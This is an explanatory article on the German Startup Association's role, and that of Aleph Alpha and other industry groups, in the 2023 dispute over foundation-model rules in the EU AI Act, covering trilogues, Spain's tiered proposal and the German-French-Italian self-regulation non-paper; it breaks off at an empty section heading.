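# The German Startup Association (Startup-Verband) and the 2023 dispute over foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

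## The Startup-Verband and the dispute over foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and by the autumn of 2023 the EU's institutions were close to a final text. The law then nearly failed over whether it should bind the companies that make foundation models or only the companies that apply them. A foundation model is a large AI model that its maker trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, was the best-known example at the time. Fortune (2023) reported in late November that Germany, France and Italy wanted the makers to regulate themselves and the stricter rules to apply to "high-risk" applications.

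Startups had a lot at stake in the dispute, but their interests differed. A few European firms, among them Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, trained large models of their own. Many more were downstream companies, which build products on models made by someone else. For example, a small company might sell software for ranking job applicants that runs on an American model. Because recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, this company has to document how its system works, including parts that only the model's maker has seen. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, recommended disclosure duties for commercial model makers partly because firms along the value chain need the information to comply with the law and build safe products. The Verfassungsblog commentary *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argued more harshly that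 exempting the makers would push the costs of compliance and liability onto thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

Aleph Alpha and Mistral had the opposite worry, that binding rules would slow them down as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese competitors. A startup lobby therefore had no single startup interest to represent.

### The association

The Startup-Verband (Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V.) is the general association of German startups. It was founded in 2012 and is based in Berlin, according to Wikipedia's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups*. In December 2023, its *Startup-Schnellcheck zur Ampel-Halbzeit* (2023), a mid-term review of the German government's startup policy, gave its membership as 1,200. Its entry in the public lobbying register of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V* (2024), reports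 1,032 members in March 2024, all but 29 of them companies or other organisations.

The Startup-Verband was a small lobby. In 2023 it spent between €140,001 and €150,000 on lobbying and had the equivalent of 1.45 full-time staff for 25 policy fields, ranging from labour law to climate protection. Its largest source of income was membership fees, which brought in a little over €1.33 million that year, ahead of commercial activities and public grants. Its only public grant above €10,000 came from the economics ministry and was worth at most €20,000. It also belonged to two European federations, Allied for Startups and the European Startup Network. Such federations give national associations a voice in Brussels, but their statements do not necessarily reflect the position of each member.

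The Startup-Verband's leadership changed in the last days of the dispute. Christian Miele was chair throughout the autumn and signed the foreword to the association's *Deutscher Startup Monitor 2023* in that role, with Magdalena Oehl as his deputy. He backed the entrepreneur Verena Pausder as his successor in the board election of 5 December, according to Startbase's *Verena Pausder introduces board team for the startup association*. Nemitz's *Verena Pausder is the new chairwoman of the German Startup Association* (2023) reported her election on 6 December, the date of the final round of AI Act talks. The article's English text also misleadingly calls her the new CEO. She chairs the board, and the register lists Christoph Stresing and Franziska Teubert-Hoffmann as managing directors.

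The Startup-Verband is easy to confuse with two other German associations. The KI Bundesverband, or German AI Association, represents AI companies, while Bitkom represents the whole digital industry, including large corporations. The Startup-Verband and the KI Bundesverband are separate bodies, but leaders of both sat on the Beirat Junge Digitale Wirtschaft, an advisory board to the economics minister. *Digitaler Pionier oder Nachzügler?*, a paper the board published in November 2023, lists among the board's members Lisa Gradow, a deputy chair of the Startup-Verband, and Jörg Bienert, chair of the KI Bundesverband. Oehl co-chaired the board.

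Foundation models do not appear to have been a priority for the Startup-Verband, which had one and a half lobbyists. In the digital policy chapter of its December 2023 review, the association complained about paper requirements for employment contracts and a digital budget that never arrived, but did not mention the AI Act. The only specific bill in its March 2024 register entry is one on cutting bureaucracy, again about paper contracts. The AI Act appears later, in the Lobbyregister's *Harmonisierte und praxisorientierte Umsetzung des EU AI Act auf nationaler Ebene etablieren* (2024), a June 2024 entry on how Germany should apply the finished law. None of this proves indifference, since the review measured the governing coalition against its own coalition agreement and could easily have left out an EU law for that reason.

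In the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V* (2026), the association asks the EU to bring large language models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant platforms. One would expect this demand from firms that depend on other companies' models, so it hints at where the association's members' interests lay. But the demand came after the dispute and concerns market power, so it can't settle what the association wanted from the AI Act in 2023.

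### Risk classes and trilogues

The AI Act grew out of European product safety law, and its original design regulates uses. It bans a few practices and imposes heavy duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, on systems whose use could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Most other software gets light duties or none. This design assumes that a system's purpose is known, but nobody can say what a foundation model is for, at least at release, since the same model may end up in a video game or in a hospital.

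After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, each adopt a position and then have to agree on one text. They do most of this in trilogues, closed negotiations that the Commission also attends. Officials prepare the political sessions in technical meetings. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for all the governments. Its mandate comes from the Permanent Representatives Committee, made up of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and it has to go back to them if it wants to offer more than the mandate allows. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the result.

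The Spanish presidency set out the timetable in a note to the ambassadors dated 17 October (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The first trilogue took place on 14 June, immediately after the Parliament's vote, and the second on 18 July. The third, on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on which systems should count as high-risk. A fourth was to follow on 24 October and a fifth on 6 December. Time was short because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and the European elections were due in June 2024.

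Critics object to the secrecy of trilogues. According to Verfassungsblog, only well-resourced and well-connected lobbyists can follow them and intervene. Given its budget, the Startup-Verband probably did not belong to that group.

### From no rules for models to Article 28b

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on foundation models or general-purpose AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's history of the drafts, so it placed no obligations on model makers as such. Later that year, the Slovenian presidency made this explicit in a draft under which general-purpose AI would fall under the law only when someone put it on the market or into service for a purpose the law covered. The firm with the recruitment software would then have had to meet all the obligations itself.

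France and then the Czech Republic moved the Council away from this. The position that governments adopted on 6 December 2022 included an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them. Makers of such systems would have had to meet high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in secondary legislation, following an impact assessment and a consultation. Model makers would therefore not have known in 2022 what their future duties would be.

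After ChatGPT's release, the Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 added the term "foundation model" to the text, and a new Article 28b imposed duties on the makers of these models whatever their eventual use. Makers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of their training data, register the model in an EU database, and give downstream companies usable documentation. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. A later presidency note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, described the two institutions as regulating different points in the value chain. The Council's article covered general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ones, while the Parliament's covered the model before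 it was built into a system and set out the requirements directly in the law.

The economics minister's advisory board disliked both drafts. In a November paper, it warned that Europe would "definitely" fall behind and claimed that both drafts classified all foundation models as high-risk. That claim was wrong about the Parliament's text, in which Article 28b gave the models a separate set of duties. It was closer to correct about the Council's, because almost any general-purpose system might be used for something high-risk. Oehl and Gradow sat on the board, but the paper was a statement by the board as a whole, not by the Startup-Verband.

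German opinion in the summer of 2023 was less hostile to binding rules than the events of November might suggest. In July the conservative opposition in the Bundestag tabled a motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), which warned that 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. The motion did not seek to delete Article 28b, but proposed applying the documentation duties only to very large developers, on a list with clear criteria, so that companies buying their models could meet their own obligations. It also proposed that smaller developers face only the rules for systems that are not high-risk, and that the copyright duties be removed.

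According to the motion, the government also struggled to take any position. The justice and economics ministries shared the formal lead on the AI Act, while the digital ministry was supposed to conduct the negotiations in Brussels. Germany had agreed to the Council's 2022 text only with a written declaration reserving the right to seek changes.

### The Spanish proposal

Spain tried to reconcile the Council's and Parliament's positions with a tiered approach that set basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. The October note to the ambassadors outlined this as a "landing zone", without legal wording, and draft articles followed on 5 November. Together, the two documents would have sorted companies as follows.

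- **Makers of any foundation model** would have had to supply technical documentation on its performance and limits, and show that they had respected copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of AI training.
- **Makers of "very capable" models** would also have had to enter the model in a public EU database, assess its systemic risks and submit to audits. Verfassungsblog adds red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards.
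- **Providers of general-purpose systems "at scale"**, meaning finished products with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, would have had to let outside experts red-team the system regularly and to run a scheme for assessing and reducing risks.

Another provision may have mattered most to the recruitment startup. If a company licensed a general-purpose system and used it for a high-risk purpose, the system's provider would have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply.

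The hard part was deciding which models were "very capable". The October note's starting point was the amount of computation used in training. A model above a certain threshold would count as very capable unless its maker could show otherwise. A new AI Office could exceptionally add a model from below the threshold, for instance after a warning from scientists. The presidency also suggested two other possible measures, the quantity of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on the model.

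This was still open after the trilogue of 24 October, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted them in the law itself. The funding of the AI Office was also unresolved. Spain had suggested a levy on the largest providers.

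On 7 November, Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, with the power to demand access to a model, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The October note had even proposed allowing a model to be suspended as a last resort.

Industry had already begun to organise. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) is a joint statement on the Spanish plan by the European AI Forum and the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. It has the same date as the October trilogue. The KI Bundesverband is a member of the forum. The Startup-Verband is not listed as an author of the statement.

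For about two weeks, a deal based on Spain's proposal looked likely. The Parliament had dropped its demand that the same rules apply to every foundation model, and the strictest duties would have applied mainly to the leading providers, most of them American.

### The meeting of 10 November

The agreement broke down within two days. On Thursday 9 November, in the Council's working party on telecommunications, several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. On Friday, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council held a technical meeting on the subject. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Taylor Wessing says they left two hours early, but its account treats the two meetings as one.

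Spain lacked the mandate partly because of the timetable. In October it had asked the ambassadors only for "early feedback" on its ideas about foundation models. It planned to draft the text first and then get a revised mandate before the December trilogue. This plan could work as long as no large government objected in the meantime.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left the room. He said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on that Friday he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. Agence Europe's *AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that the objecting governments wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk and not regulate the models. It also announced another technical meeting for 14 November.

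Germany, France and Italy, three of the EU's 27 governments, could put the whole AI Act in danger because they needed only one more government, even Malta's, to block it. The Council adopts a law of this kind by qualified majority, which normally takes at least 15 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries account for roughly 47 per cent, which leaves about 53 per cent for the other 24. They could not have blocked the law by themselves because the EU treaties, to prevent a few large states from acting alone, require at least four members for a blocking minority. Without a fourth, the majority counts as reached.

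## The German, French and Italian proposal and Aleph Alpha's part in it

On Saturday 18 November, eight days after the walkout, Germany, France and Italy set out their objections in a non-paper, an informal position document used in EU negotiations. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* described this as a U-turn and a compromise based on tiers as receding. The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, is two pages long and leaves much unspecified.

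### The three governments' plan

The governments wanted the AI Act to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because they believed the risks lie in the application. They asked the negotiators to distinguish models from the general-purpose AI systems built on them, and were open to rules for the systems. Fortune explained that under this plan the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4.

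Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow principles from the G7 countries' talks on AI, known as the Hiroshima process, and the approach of Article 69 of the draft law, which encouraged voluntary codes. The three governments opposed both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and Spain's proposed tiers.

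The only mandatory part of this self-regulation would have been for developers to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The card would have had to include the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and its limits. The governments left the details to best practice among developers, and listed what the industry already published: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, potential limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security.

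The three governments were more tentative about supervision, writing that an AI governance body "could" help develop guidelines and "could" check how developers applied the model cards. Companies were to have an easy way to report breaches to this body, which should make any suspected violation public. There would be no sanctions at first.

The governments wanted to protect European startups, yet they rejected the tiers, whose strictest duties would have fallen mostly on American companies. The think tank The Future Society counted about ten providers in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters article published by Euronews, reported the governments' explanation that customers might trust smaller European providers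 less if the rules bound only the big ones. That argument is missing from the two-page text, so Reuters may have seen a different version. Reuters also described the commitments as voluntary and binding only on companies that signed up, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory model cards.

### A model card that leaves something out

The developer of the recruitment startup's model might know that the model underrates applicants with gaps in their CVs, but leave this off the model card.

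1. The developer publishes the card and releases the model. It has breached the code, because the card must cover the model's limits, but it needed nobody's approval.
2. The startup notices the skewed rankings and reports the developer to the governance body. The governments offered this route to companies and did not mention rejected applicants or outside researchers.
3. The authority makes the suspected violation public. The developer may lose customers over this, but it faces no other pressure at this stage.
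4. If the developer corrects the card, the matter ends. If it refuses, the authority cannot fine it, because there are no sanctions yet.
5. An observation period runs out. The governments wanted it to have a "defined duration" but did not define one. If developers have repeatedly breached the transparency requirements by then and left the reported breaches uncorrected, an analysis and an impact assessment follow. After that, the EU "could" set up a system of sanctions.

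A penalty would probably have taken years, if it came at all, and would presumably have applied only to new breaches, since the EU does not normally punish companies retroactively. The startup would have been worse off than the developer, because it would have had to meet the law's binding high-risk duties while relying on a model card that hid the problem.

Even this slow procedure would not have led to a penalty if the developer had disclosed the weakness and released the model anyway. The governments tied later sanctions to breaches of the transparency requirements, and a developer that accurately describes a flawed model in its model card has not breached them.

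### The German government's reasons

Robert Habeck, the economics minister and vice-chancellor, had set out his position in Rome on 30 October, when he met the Italian and French economics ministers, Adolfo Urso and Bruno Le Maire. In their joint statement, included in the Italian Embassy in Paris's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, Habeck said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe and applying it across the economy. He wanted rules "where specific risks arise in application". He also asked for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", but did not yet reject all binding rules for models. The three ministers backed a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models.

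Officials in Berlin had worried for some time about depending on foreign models. In a government briefing published by the freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat, they warned of companies that could not easily switch providers and of German-trained talent moving abroad. They wrote that without its own foundation models, Germany would also have less influence over the models' quality, language and fit with regulation. They named Aleph Alpha's Luminous as one of the relatively successful German models.

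Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" to play in the top AI league. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, said the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in a field still undefined technologically and legally. Her argument supports waiting before setting rules for models, while Wissing's would rule them out permanently.

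Wissing's argument does not fit the recruitment case well. The harm occurs in the application, but its cause is in the model, and only the developer knew about that cause. By proposing compulsory model cards, the governments accepted that downstream companies need information from the developer. Their disagreement with the Parliament was therefore over whether anyone should be able to enforce the duty to provide it, and what else developers should have to do.

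### What Aleph Alpha asked for

Jonas Andrulis, the founder and managing director of Aleph Alpha, had objected to Article 28b in May, when the Parliament's text was still a draft. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, his written statement for the Bundestag digital committee's hearing on generative AI on 24 May, he put his company's funding up to then at €28 million, three orders of magnitude below OpenAI's. He argued that large foreign corporations could meet documentation duties with armies of lawyers, but startups could not.

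He asked how a small company was supposed to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would need to have or buy expertise in everything from constitutional law to environmental protection, at a cost nobody could predict. He had similar doubts about the technical documentation, the summary of copyrighted training data, and the duty to have independent experts help evaluate the model. He wrote that the law was already creating costs because customers were anticipating its requirements in contract negotiations.

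Andrulis did accept that developers owe their customers transparency about their methods and some control over the environment in which the model runs. Companies that use generative AI, especially in high-risk applications, need both to meet their own responsibilities, he wrote. Aleph Alpha was also selling these things, and advertised "explainable and trustworthy AI in fully sovereign applications" in a press release on Presseportal. Andrulis wanted the law to leave data protection, copyright and climate protection to other legislation.

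On 24 October, Aleph Alpha signed a joint statement with the European AI Forum, Lengoo and Nyonic that set out a detailed alternative. The signatories did not oppose tiers, but they objected to Spain's plan to define them by the amount of computation used in training. They argued that this amount has no bearing on a model's risk, and that a fixed threshold would need constant updating and be easy to get around.

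They proposed to sort models by openness instead. All developers would have had to document the model, its training data, its known risks, its evaluation results and its environmental impact, and to red-team it internally. A developer that published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties. Developers of closed models would have had to do much more:

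- Before release, they would have had outside testers, vetted by the AI Office, look for vulnerabilities, and would have submitted the results to the Office. They would also have needed a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones.
- After release, independent auditors would have checked their compliance regularly on behalf of the AI Office.
- They would have had to give downstream companies information about the model and its risks.

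The forum's plan went well beyond what the German government asked for 25 days later. The non-paper provided for no outside testers or auditors, and it rejected tiers altogether. In the recruitment case, an auditor might have found the missing entry on the model card without waiting for a complaint. A weakness of the forum's plan was that developers could count as open while withholding intellectual property and business secrets, so much would have depended on how broadly the AI Office interpreted that exception.

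It is also unclear how firmly Aleph Alpha supported the joint statement. The transparency group LobbyControl obtained some of the company's lobby papers, in which, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the application of models. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have signed a compromise with other firms while asking the government for more than the compromise contained.

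### Did Aleph Alpha and Mistral cause the governments' position?

Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* attributed the U-turn to pressure from national AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". In LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt (2024) accused the two startups of using privileged access to their governments to free themselves from regulation in time.

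There is strong evidence that Aleph Alpha had access to the German government. Corporate Europe Observatory counted twelve meetings from June to November 2023 in which the company met ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August, Andrulis met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. The company joined the lobbying register that month and named the AI Act as one of its subjects in its first entry (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023).

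Aleph Alpha reported lobbying costs of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time staff, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). The Startup-Verband spent about four times as much. Aleph Alpha listed memberships only in Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband, so the entry gives no sign that its case reached the government through the Startup-Verband.

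Aleph Alpha's funding ties are mostly with German industry. On 6 November 2023, three days before Germany spoke out against rules for foundation models in the Council's working party, the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha Raises $500 Million for European OpenAI Rival* (2023) listed the Schwarz Group, Bosch's venture arm, SAP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise among the investors. Habeck posed with Andrulis and the investors for a photograph printed in E3 Magazine. The company reported no public grants above €10,000 for 2023. Habeck had a political stake in its success, but these records do not show that the state had a financial one.

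In France the ties were more personal. Cédric O, a former state secretary for digital affairs, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and its main lobbyist. In 2022, while in office, he said that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. A year later he wrote that the planned rules in effect prohibited European language models. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, Dust, came close to describing direct influence. After a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited, he wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce something based on it the next. But he was speaking about France and his own advice, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not say which announcement he meant.

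The timing also fits the critics' account. In July the German opposition was still complaining that the government struggled to take a position. The government had a firm position by November, and Aleph Alpha's meetings took place during those months.

However, the central argument predated the meetings, and these companies were not the only ones to make it. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The Commission had also built its 2021 proposal on this idea. Table.Media reported the day before the non-paper appeared that BDI and MEDEF, the big industry federations of Germany and France, had also written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier regime.

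Habeck was also interested in AI before the meetings. He had raised it with the companies of the DAX 40, Germany's leading share index, on 21 February, according to a draft invitation in the documents from FragDenStaat. Italy also complicates the critics' argument, because it signed the same paper and none of them names an Italian company comparable to Mistral. A source close to the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly come to support the French position, so some of the pressure on Germany may have come from France.

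Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. People can write malware in C, Mensch argued, but nobody regulates the language, and the law should likewise target uses of foundation models. After the December deal, Aleph Alpha wrote that legal uncertainty must not harm smaller providers like itself. The German ministers presented their position as a matter of principle and competitiveness. According to IAPP, France and Germany also argued openly in the negotiations that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer under the rules.

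The documents contain no evidence that a ministry changed its position after a meeting with Aleph Alpha or took a passage from one of its papers. Corporate Europe Observatory says the government "picked up" the company's point about applications, but the government would have said the same thing if it already held that view. It seems most likely that Aleph Alpha reinforced an existing inclination and gave ministers a German company to cite as an example. Nobody outside the ministries can tell from these documents whether ministers would have gone as far without the company.

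### The objections to self-regulation

The Parliament rejected the proposal within days. Table.Media reported on 21 November that a deal would be very difficult because the Parliament insisted on binding rules for models, but no qualified majority for them was in sight in the Council. Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the law for the Greens in the Parliament, said in Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) that self-regulation did not sufficiently address the concerns about such powerful systems. The Spanish presidency thanked the three governments for their contribution and said it would keep looking for an agreement.

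AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that people would regard "a weakened or failed AI Act" as a historic failure if the law left out foundation models. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, urged the three countries not to give in to the tech industry, according to ANSA (2023). She called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one that companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability.

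The researcher Jascha Bareis, who wrote the Verfassungsblog commentary, criticized the phrase "mandatory self-regulation", asking how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He overstated his case in writing that there would be no external check at all, since the governance body could have checked the model cards, though the governments did not commit to such checks. He was right that there would be no sanctions in the initial period. He also pointed out that even the United States had turned away from deregulation and had just ordered developers of foundation models to notify the government of their safety tests. President Biden had issued that order on 30 October, the day of the Rome meeting.

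At a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December, one expert objected that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it loses interest, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. This is a good argument against codes of conduct, but a weaker one against the model cards, which developers would have had to publish.

The governments defended the lack of sanctions by saying these could be added later, once regulators had seen which failures occurred and how best to deal with them. This argument has some merit, since the European AI Forum and Aleph Alpha had themselves said that how to evaluate foundation models and reduce their risks was an unsolved question. But they blamed this largely on a lack of transparency, and wanted outside testers and auditors for closed models from the start.

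## What the Startup-Verband and its European allies asked for

Germany, France and Italy presented their plan as good for European startups. No public response from the Startup-Verband has been found, nor has any other statement of its own on foundation models from June to December 2023. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of what the association told the Bundestag the following spring and what a federation it belonged to asked for.

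In May 2024, after the European Parliament had passed the law, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on how Germany should apply it. The *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), the verbatim record, contains the opening statement of Nicole Büttner-Thiel, a deputy chair of the Startup-Verband and the founder of the AI company Merantix Momentum. She said that the association welcomed a comprehensive legal framework in principle, comparing startups to players in a game that needs referees, but that she was very worried about a competitive disadvantage for Germany. She did not mention foundation models, but this reveals little about the association's position on them because the hearing was about applying the law. The association may have accepted the law in principle and still opposed one chapter of it.

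### The startup associations' statements

Several startup associations issued joint texts on the AI Act in the spring and summer of 2023. The first demand in Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023), of 13 March, was a "pragmatic and proportional approach" to defining high-risk systems. In June, the French startup association France Digitale published *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023), in which it and its partners welcomed the progress made on the needs of startups and small companies. They asked for a balance between protecting users and leaving startups able to innovate and compete. The announcement does not name the partners, so it is unclear whether the Startup-Verband was one of them.

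The link to Allied for Startups is firmer because the Startup-Verband's lobbying-register entry of March 2024 lists the federation among its memberships. Allied for Startups' *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups* (2023) appeared on 12 June, two days before the Parliament's vote. Much of it deals with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. The federation wanted these to be free of charge and more uniform across the EU. It also wanted the law to presume that a high-risk system complies if it meets all the requirements when it leaves the sandbox. It welcomed the idea of a European AI governance body and asked for startups to sit on any committee advising it.

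On general-purpose AI, Allied for Startups warned against "overregulating the use of foundation models", since burdensome requirements could hurt startups that rely heavily on them. This position left room for some rules, and it shows that the federation saw startups mainly as users of models.

By the autumn Allied for Startups had hardened its position. Its paper *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* dates from 23 October, the day before the fourth trilogue. The federation argued that any regulation of general-purpose systems and foundation models would harm startups by creating legal ambiguity, raising barriers to entry and duplicating copyright law. It asked the EU to enforce its existing laws and assess how well they worked "before even considering enacting new ones". It criticised the Parliament's plan but did not mention Spain's tiers, which would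 have spared most model makers the heavier duties.

It is unclear how far the Startup-Verband shared this view. Allied for Startups wrote for itself "and its Members" but did not name them in this text or in the web version, *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups*. The Startup-Verband was probably a member by then, as its register entry dates from only five months later. There is no evidence that it helped write or approve the statement.

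The position of its other federation, the European Startup Network, is unclear. Table.Media's *Start-up associations* (2025) reported that leading European startup associations had jointly called for clear priorities in AI policy, and that Verena Pausder, the Startup-Verband's chair, wanted rules that strengthen innovation. By then the AI Act had been in force for half a year.

### The wider digital industry

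Associations that represent the whole digital industry publicly backed the three governments. On 23 November, five days after the date of the non-paper, 33 of them signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They supported member states' attempt to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency standards, and argued that nobody could measure which models were "very capable". Bitkom and ZVEI, the association of the electrical and digital industry, signed for Germany, but the Startup-Verband and its two European federations did not. The signatories nevertheless emphasized startups, warning that overregulation could kill young companies or drive them out of Europe, as Reuters reported in The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (2023).

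DIGITALEUROPE wrote that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for a single AI-enabled product. This appears to be the top of a range in a study for the Commission. The study's estimate was €193,000 to €330,050 for a company that has to set up a quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 for one that already has such a system. These estimates apply only to high-risk products, not to any product with AI in it, as DIGITALEUROPE implied, and they don't cover duties on model makers. The startup that sells recruitment software would have had to pay these costs under the governments' plan as well.

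Bitkom endorsed the non-paper by name on the same day. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), its president, Ralf Wintergerst, called the tiered approach a wrong turn because a model's size does not measure its risk. He also argued that a model maker cannot foresee, let alone prevent, everything that applications built on the model will do. This is a good objection to making developers answer for every later use, but it is less convincing against a duty to document what they already know, for example that a model underrates applicants with gaps in their CVs.

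The KI Bundesverband, or German AI Association, agreed with the governments only in part. In June it had sounded much like the others when it accused the Parliament of an "unfounded and disproportionate" fear of a new technology (KI Bundesverband, 2023). Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, also signed the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), in which business leaders asked the EU to revise the draft. But the association's members included both developers of foundation models and companies that built on them. Its July paper, *Towards the finish line* (2023), prints a complaint by Aleph Alpha about Article 28b near one by super.AI, which builds on other firms' models and worried about depending on OpenAI.

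In that paper the association still rejected the Parliament's article, but it outlined alternative duties for developers. Developers would have had to document their cybersecurity tests and give authorities documentation on request, including on the sources of their training data. The association also suggested benchmark tests that a certification authority would design and supervise.

On 30 November, six days before the final trilogue, the German AI Association (2023) agreed with the governments that the law should concentrate on applications, and it shared their distrust of tiers based on computing power. But it also wanted "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a defined set of developers. It supported the spirit of a Commission compromise that would have required model makers to inform the companies building on their models.

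The table compares these demands with the governments' plan.

| | Non-paper | Allied for Startups (October) | DIGITALEUROPE | KI Bundesverband (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties for makers of foundation models** | Compulsory model cards and codes of conduct | None | Transparency standards | A defined list of minimum duties |
| **Stricter duties for the most capable models** | Against | Not mentioned | Against | Against, for lack of clear criteria |
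| **General-purpose systems** | Open to rules | Against rules | Not high-risk merely for lacking a set purpose | Rules for high-risk uses |
| **Information for downstream companies** | Through model cards | Not mentioned | Companies divide the responsibilities among themselves | Makers must supply enough for customers to comply |

Allied for Startups wanted less regulation than the German government, since it opposed any rules for general-purpose systems and proposed no alternative to rules for models. Its statement came 26 days before the non-paper, so it may have accepted the governments' compromise later. Of these associations, only Bitkom explicitly endorsed the whole proposal.

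The governments and industry groups agreed more on technical standards. According to a Euractiv report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*, the governments thought European standards could help the rules adapt to new developments. Allied for Startups had asked in June for startups to join the talks on standards, and the KI Bundesverband wanted industry experts closely involved. The governments also wanted to postpone sanctions. Allied for Startups did not discuss sanctions in October, nor did DIGITALEUROPE or the KI Bundesverband's November statement.

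### Would the rules have created legal ambiguity?

Allied for Startups argued that rules for systems without a specific purpose would leave startups unable to tell whether their AI was risky.

This was a reasonable complaint about the Council's 2022 text, which tied the duties of a general-purpose system's maker to high-risk uses that might never occur. It was weaker against the Parliament's Article 28b or the Spanish tiers. Both imposed duties on the model's maker however the model was used, and the risk class of a startup's product would still have depended on the product's purpose. Recruitment software would have been high-risk, but a program for writing advertising copy would not.

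The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) had a better case on the wording of the drafts. It complained that the negotiators had no agreed meaning for "foundation model" and "general purpose AI", "developer" and "provider", or "model" and "system". BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), issued by associations of European and international IT companies, also criticised unclear scopes and definitions. The distinctions could matter a great deal to a startup that fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains someone else's model further on its own data. If the law counted the startup as a developer, it would take on a developer's duties. The association's statement treated such firms as downstream companies, but a court would look at the law's definitions. This is a reason to define the terms properly, as the association demanded, but the law could do that without leaving models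 out.

### The survey behind the 45 per cent

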